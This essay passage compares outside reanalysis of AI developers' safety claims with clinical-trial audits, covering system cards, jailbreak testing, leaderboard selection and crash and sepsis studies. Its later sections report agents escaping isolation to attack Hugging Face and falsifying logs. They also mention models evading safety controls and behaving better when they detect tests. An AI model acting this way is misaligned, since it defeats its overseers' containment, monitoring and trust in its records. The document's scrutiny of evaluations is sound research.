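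The short-term data fit this second view better. Disclosure of company funding lowered doctors' confidence in one experiment and made no clear difference in two others. For some months after critical coverage of statins, more people stopped taking them. But none of these studies tested whether a favourable check raises trust, or followed people long enough to show how years of regular checking would affect it.

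A fall in trust can also be the right response. If an outside evaluator finds a dangerous fault in an AI model, people should trust that model less. A clean result for the next model may not increase their trust unless they can understand what the evaluator examined. Simple ratings don't easily solve this problem. O'Neill points out that school league tables are easy to read but rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that exam marks in every subject are equivalent. A label that only called an AI model "safe" would have a similar weakness, because readers could not tell which uses and dangers the evaluator had considered.

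## What AI developers' safety claims rest on

AI developers make their most detailed safety claims in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos answers more of them, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the card itself. Its claims include scores that outsiders could in principle reproduce and assurances about its own conduct that they mostly have to take on trust.

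### Four kinds of claim

A test score is usually the easiest claim to check. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A high score is a warning sign because the knowledge tested could help someone make a known biological weapon. Anthropic names the organisations that wrote the test and gives the average score of human experts (0.221) and the scores of two earlier models. Someone with the questions and the model could run the test again.

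But scores also depend on how a developer runs the test. Anthropic had recently updated its version, and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old one (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably does not consider such small differences meaningful, but a less careful developer could present either result as evidence of a trend.

A second kind of claim is that a model has not crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 is below its CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists whose skills are the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. No single score can show whether a model has crossed this threshold. Experts planned attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable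 to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts rated it as comparable to a world-leading expert.

Other results were less reassuring. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Mythos 5.1 also passed Anthropic's benchmark for notable ability in predicting which altered virus shells would assemble.

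Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty", because it rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. According to the critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, developers usually fail to explain why strong-looking results indicate safety. Anthropic does explain its reasoning here, but readers would need the experts' full comments and the transcripts to judge whether the model's weaknesses outweigh its strengths.

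The evidence on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to check. The threshold is met if a model can replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1 and on internal measures of research speed. It quotes no specific examples of that experience, and it removed many of the measures from the public version of its latest risk report. It did not run its older automated tests because recent models had become too capable for them.

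METR, a third-party evaluator, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. It called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten working days to try the model on a few tasks of its own. The FDA similarly relied on company data when it reran the avacopan analysis, although METR also collected some new results.

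A third kind of claim is that safeguards work. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The value of this finding depends on how hard people looked and what they would have counted as critical. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a method that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. This calculation is optimistic because real attackers learn from their failures.

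Safeguards matter more as models become more capable, because once a developer accepts that its model has a dangerous ability, its claim that the model is safe to release rests largely on the safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters.

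The fourth kind of claim concerns the company's practices. Anthropic states that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions about what it may collect, and owners can check this in their server logs. It also states that it uses only data-work platforms that share its commitment to fair pay, and that it has security controls against theft of the model. Checking the last two statements would require contracts, internal records or an inspection.

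Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. It found the model working around safety controls, or starting helper programs with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The card's summary gives this percentage but not the number of responses monitored. If that number was ten million, there could have been almost 1,000 such cases.

### How many claims outsiders can verify

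Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

Chaudhury found three main problems: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the material needed to repeat the test. Anthropic's September card has at least two of them. It describes the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible", which readers could interpret in many ways. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the research-speed measures that it redacted.

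An unverifiable claim may still be true, so the 21% does not measure how often developers mislead. The study is also small, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The actual uncertainty is greater because claims from the same document tend to share the same faults. Another researcher using a different rubric might also classify some claims differently.

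In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated a larger sample of 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. He rated 38.1% of them well supported. Safety claims were rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies cover different documents and apply different standards, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found that most claims lacked full support.

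Developers may be becoming less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index covers much more than safety, and its average can change with the mix of companies or questions. It found that companies tend to disclose test results but reveal much less about their methods, how outsiders were involved, and whether test questions overlapped with training data. The large American developers scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

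Reporting standards address incomplete descriptions of tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, as a counterpart to medicine's CONSORT. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a published model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three predate the standard, so the comparison cannot show whether developers have followed it since.

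A card could meet all 28 criteria and still be wrong, because a reporting standard cannot detect a mistake in the underlying records. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected two errors in its card for Claude Mythos 5. It had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section, which a reader could have noticed by comparing the two. It had also described a change in how it graded one test, but the published runs did not use that change. An outsider would have needed the grading code or the graded answers to find that mistake.

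### The trial and the evaluation side by side

Most steps in a clinical trial have a rough equivalent in an AI evaluation, and similar distortions can enter at each.

| In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and statistical analysis plan | Test plan, with thresholds set in advance | The developer drops a test or moves a threshold after seeing results |
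| Comparison drug and dose | Comparison models, and the tools, time and attempts that the tested model gets | Too little effort makes a dangerous ability look weak |
| Patient records and case report forms | Transcripts | The developer publishes only rates and selected excerpts |
| Blinding | Test conditions that the model cannot tell from ordinary use | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
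| Adjudication committee | Graders, who may be people, programs or other AI models | Graders make mistakes, and staff recheck only the inconvenient ones |
| Database lock | A fixed model version and a dated set of results | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| Trial registry | No general counterpart | Unfavourable tests and variants stay hidden |
| Journal article | System card | The summary is more reassuring than the results |

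The lack of a registry of evaluations may be the most serious gap. Turner and colleagues could measure the bias in antidepressant research because the FDA had a full list of trials. Nobody outside a developer has such a list of its evaluations. When Anthropic stopped running its older research tests, it said so and explained why. It also announced that it would drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. But if a developer dropped a test with an alarming result and didn't disclose it, there would be no public record that the test had been run.

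The DNA test also shows how grading can fail. A program scores each design on five criteria, and Mythos 5.1 met all five for one of ten dangerous viruses. Anthropic warns that the program may reject some workable approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Experts could estimate the error rate by regrading a random sample of transcripts without knowing the original grades. The sample should include both passes and failures, because the avacopan trial showed that checking for only one kind of error can shift a result.

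Keeping the model version fixed is harder than locking a database, because developers often test a model while they are still changing it. Anthropic's experts generally worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. This was sensible, but Anthropic suspects that the earlier version also had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the finished model. Weak scientific judgement was among its main reasons for placing the model below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic found the same weaknesses in the finished model, but says the difference between the versions modestly lowered its confidence.

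Changing a model during testing can also make it safer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings to OpenAI four days later. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI supplied updated variants on 6 November, and the updated version of that variant refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A dated record of versions and results would show readers both the early failure and the later improvement, whereas either score alone would show only one of them.

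### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers care a great deal about their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

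Testing many variants and publishing the best score raises the result even if none of the variants is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good, and each measured score equals the true level plus a random error that follows the usual bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one variant scores less than x standard deviations above its true level. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 27 do so is

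Φ(x)^27

This equals one half when x is about 1.95, so the best of the 27 scores is equally likely to fall above or below that point. The best score averages slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. The average would be about 1.2 for five variants and 1.5 for ten.

If each variant received 1,000 votes and had a true win rate of 50%, the standard deviation of its measured win rate would be 1.6 percentage points. The highest-scoring of the 27 would appear to win about 53.2% of the time. Four times as many votes would halve both the standard deviation and this exaggeration. A developer can remove the exaggeration by scoring the top variant again with fresh votes.

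This calculation does not show how much Meta gained. Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so choosing the highest scorer would also tend to pick a better model. The winning score would still tend to overstate that model's quality.

The researchers also found that the companies that received the most data from the site had an advantage. They estimate that even limited extra data from the Arena could improve a model's relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions. They conclude that developers were adapting models to the Arena more than improving them in general.

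The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, although the Arena measures only which answers people prefer. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, and the lowest-scoring of 27 equally dangerous variants would score about two standard deviations below its true level. A developer can also get a low score by giving the model too few attempts or poor tools, much as a drug company can test a rival drug at too low a dose. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* alleges that companies underestimate their models' abilities in this way and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

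### Where the comparison fails

Replication is the most expensive check in medicine, but outsiders can repeat many AI tests for far less than the cost of a clinical trial, which can make it one of the cheapest checks in AI. In the virus-shell test, each attempt used one graphics processor for up to 24 hours and at most two million tokens, the word fragments by which developers measure and price a model's work. Anthropic made eight attempts in each of five conditions, for a total of 40 attempts and at most 80 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an output price of $40 per million tokens, so 80 million would cost $3,200.

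Outsiders can rerun a developer's tests only if they can use the right model. Fable's safeguards would block many biology tests, Mythos is open only to vetted users, and Anthropic's experts used a version that the company does not sell. Tests that rely on human experts are also still slow and expensive, so outsiders may have to reanalyse the developer's transcripts of those tests instead of collecting new ones.

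The rapid release of new AI models is another obstacle to reanalysis. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and an update for two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. It then published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model on 26 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Siebert and colleagues typically waited eight months for trial data. After a similar wait, an AI reanalysis would probably concern a model that few people still used, although it could show whether the developer's methods and past claims deserved confidence.

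Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on public test questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1, although it had stated otherwise. The reported scores came from a separate set of questions not used in training, so the leak did not directly inflate them. But an outsider who reran the public questions would have got a misleading result. Keeping questions secret prevents this, but makes it harder for readers to judge whether the questions are good.

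An AI model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and then behave differently in ordinary use. Medicine has no close parallel, since patients may take their tablets more reliably in a trial, but the drug itself acts in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on the same problem. Rerunning the test would not help, because the model could recognise it again and produce the same reassuring result. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be better evidence, but developers hold most of them.

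The hardest problem is that AI safety often lacks an agreed endpoint. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient had a heart attack, but they broadly agree on what one is and that fewer are better. AI developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts, and OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A company can also revise its thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 report. Such changes may be improvements, but they make it harder to compare results from successive models.

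Even a numerical threshold may not settle a safety question. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its training to refuse, could run a campaign to manipulate people. The score fell within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" level of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had become too capable for the test and the people being manipulated were simulated. These are good reasons to doubt the test, and the company disclosed the score. A trial protocol, however, would have specified in advance what a score in that range meant.

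## Independent reanalyses of AI developers' claims so far

Few outsiders have checked an AI developer's safety claim against the developer's own records. The older attempts concern cars and hospital software rather than chatbots, but they are still useful because the claims were specific and the checkers explained their methods. The checks of Tesla's Autosteer, Epic's sepsis model and OpenAI's GPT-4 began before 2025, and the companies have since changed or replaced all three products.

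### Tesla's missing miles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash involving the system in Florida in May 2016. In January 2017 it announced that airbag-deployment crashes per mile had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car. NHTSA had calculated the figure from Tesla's data, and Tesla promoted it, according to Claims Journal (2019). The agency did not publish the number of crashes or the mileage.

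Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. NHTSA refused because it thought disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After the court issued an opinion against the agency, the government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company described the spreadsheet's contents in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). It had no outside funding for the lawsuit or the analysis.

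| Mileage readings in the data | Cars | Crashes before Autosteer | Miles counted before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles counted after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One reading before and a later one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No installation readings, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
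| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA's totals give 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer was installed and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But NHTSA had divided all the crashes by only some of the miles. For 14,260 cars, it counted 15 crashes before installation but none of the miles the cars had driven by then. For another 8,881, it left out every mile between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after. Those gaps totaled about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for the same cars.

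Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and here it inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate. By a rough calculation, adding 41 million miles to the "before" period would eliminate the fall in the crash rate. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how many of the missing miles belong to that period.

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete readings. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Because there were so few crashes, a rough 95% interval for the rise runs from 4% to more than 140%. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not treat this as proof that Autosteer was dangerous. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, which suggests that even the complete records may contain errors. Some of the early miles were also driven before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking. NHTSA had not asked for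 data on the same models without Autopilot, which would have been a natural comparison group.

Tesla objected that the analysis ignored most of the cars. That is true of the 59% figure, but the other cars lacked the mileage data needed for the calculation. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the report "with interest". It had already described its own assessment as "cursory" in May 2018. The reanalysis removed the evidence for a 40% benefit without establishing Autosteer's true effect. In December 2023, after a longer NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention.

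### Waymo's published crashes

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Few companies publish their mileage, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes downloadable files listing its miles in each location and its crashes, with the identifier of each federal report (Waymo, 2025). It also provides past versions of the data. An outsider can look up the federal report on a crash that Waymo has counted and see whether the company has changed its figures.

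In September 2026 Waymo said its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported. For crashes with serious injuries, Waymo gives a reduction of 94%, or 47 fewer crashes, based on data through March 2026. That implies its cars were in about three serious crashes where human drivers would have been in about 50. Even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right, three crashes are so few that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

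The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers analysed 736 federal crash reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies must report even trivial bumps, while the records for human drivers include only crashes that police recorded. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

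IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The Austin result rests on only 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average rate, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not then operate.

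This supports Waymo's claim, but the data are not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and its staff wrote the accounts of its crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how complete such accounts are by running an AI model on the narratives from every company that reports to NHTSA and comparing its output with the coded fields in the same reports. In 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury, the narrative omitted the injury, so the model classified the crash as one in which nobody would have called the police. Similar omissions led to the same classification in 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off and 46% of those in which the report named a police agency.

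The institute's readers may have missed crashes for the same reason. But they would have had to miss about 136 reportable crashes, more than twice as many as they found, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. Human drivers also don't report every crash that a reasonable person would, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

The injury figures need more caution because about half of the driverless cars in Jang's data had no passengers when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their figure rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Empty seats, rather than better driving, therefore explain part of the lower injury rate. This adjustment is only approximate because cars with passengers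 may also take different routes at different times.

Jang's study also shows how a company's wording can influence a reanalysis. In 26 crashes, the coded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The AI model classified only seven of them that way, even though it was instructed to judge by the point of contact alone. Jang used the coded damage instead for the main analysis of rear-end crashes. Automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

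No other company had published enough mileage data for the insurance institute to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues also warn that people cannot keep reading every narrative by hand as fleets grow. Jang's approach is faster and needs no mileage data, but it can only compare the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, not how often they crash.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

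Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. The software includes a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can treat it early. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

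In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They did not need Epic's data, because the hospital already ran the model and had its own patients' records. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

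Much of the difference came from timing. The Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis began. When it also included scores from the first three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often suspected an infection and ordered tests, and the model can pick up on those orders. A high AUC may then show that the model is detecting what doctors are already doing, which is of little use as a warning.

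Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital and that other customers had seen good results. Tuning the alert setting would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which measures performance across all possible settings. Retraining the model on local patients could change the AUC, and Epic later released a version that hospitals train on their own records.

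In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, examined the original model's timing more closely in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when the team counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Both studies come from one hospital system, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but any hospital that runs such a model can repeat the test.

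### When "no significant effect" sounds like safety

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4, then its leading model, helped people with tasks related to biological threats. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students.

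OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", though it called the result inconclusive and said more research was needed. It had used a stricter threshold for significance because it tested several outcomes. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this correction was too severe for a study of danger, and that the gain in accuracy would have been significant without it. He was working from the published results, not the participants' individual scores.

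OpenAI used a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance. In a drug trial, this makes it harder for a sponsor to claim a benefit by testing many outcomes. In a trial of a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from finding no significant effect, and the stricter threshold makes that result more likely.

The size of the trial matters just as much. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is about

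2.8 × √(2/n)

With 25 people in each group, this is 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. If GPT-4's true effect was 0.5, usually called medium, the trial had only about a 40% chance of finding it. Correcting for ten comparisons would have reduced that chance to about 15%. Pooling the experts and students would increase power, but it might hide a larger effect among just the experts or just the students.

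A developer that wants to claim safety should, as in a non-inferiority trial, decide in advance how much help would be worrying and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. A wide interval would then count against the claim, giving the developer a reason to recruit more participants. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had agreed how large an increase in scores would mean a meaningful increase in risk.

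Later trials have given mixed results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported a trial in which people planned a biological task over two days. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for users of Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for users of Claude Opus 4. Each group had only about ten people, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap for Opus 4. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

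In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a larger trial, registered in advance, that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with or without AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76, so it would have been fair to report in a headline that AI made no significant difference.

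But so few people succeeded that the main outcome could show little about whether AI helped. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. In an analysis that combined results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Although they chose this analysis after the trial, it describes the uncertainty better than the p-value does. The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

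### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the closest outsiders have come to reading an AI developer's raw records of a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own, and isolated them from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

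METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three investigators examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

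OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 more, found by a simple search for agents that had used an improvised message board. Some of these were duplicates. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

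The investigators also checked how complete their record was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 read forms from patients they had chosen because something had gone wrong, and could not make such an estimate.

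METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier reports had suggested that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, which had not seen them. The two accounts agree on the main events and on one important cause: some ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

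OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI's post mentions this belief, but its summary makes the attack look more like a search for answers than an attempt to pass a check dishonestly. The scorer did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing.

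The two reports also disagree about tampering. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI saw to manipulate the records affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection. The false entries it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from those METR read. Someone with access to both sets of logs could check this, but neither report does.

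OpenAI disclosed some embarrassing facts that METR did not investigate. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the staff decided not to stop the test. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack. A company has little reason to invent such details, so they are credible even without an outside check.

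OpenAI's reassuring statements deserve more doubt. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that its usual product safeguards can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. No outsider tested either claim. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitoring would naturally do well on that case.

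### What METR could not examine

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. It also ended on 13 July, although agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

The exclusion of training matters most because the failure may have begun well before the test. OpenAI reports that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training rewarded some of this behaviour. Only OpenAI has examined the evidence for this. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, another evaluator, to let outsiders inspect training runs. It also reports that Michael Chen, a science adviser to a California state agency,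 read the two reports and called for a third party to study OpenAI's training findings.

METR's reliance on AI was another weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they concede that they had to trust the model substantially and might not have noticed if it had lied.

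OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had included more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings but admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. Duke's reviewers in the avacopan case would have faced much sharper criticism if they had made a similar admission about Amgen.

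Even so, the investigation found facts that were not in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI gave METR more data when METR asked. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

### What each check depended on

| Case | Evidence | How outsiders got it | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer | Tesla's crash and mileage data | Lawsuit | Removed the basis for the 40% figure |
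| Waymo | Federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage | Required reports, voluntary mileage | Supported a lower crash rate on city streets |
| Epic sepsis model | A hospital's own patient records | The hospital was a customer | Found much lower accuracy |
| GPT-4 trial | OpenAI's published results | Public | Showed that "not significant" was weak evidence of safety |
| Active Site trial | New participants | Ran its own trial | Left a moderate effect possible |
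| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's transcripts and messages | OpenAI's consent | Changed the account of the scale and motive |

The Autosteer and Hugging Face investigations were reanalyses of unpublished company data. Quality Control Systems Corp. had to sue for its data, and then received every row that NHTSA had used. METR needed OpenAI's consent. It got its data within weeks and could ask for more, but OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could edit the report. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined a public ranking of chatbots, also drew mainly on existing data.

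The Waymo studies used crash data that the law required the company to report and mileage data that it released voluntarily. A competitor can therefore still prevent outsiders from calculating its crash rate by withholding its mileage.

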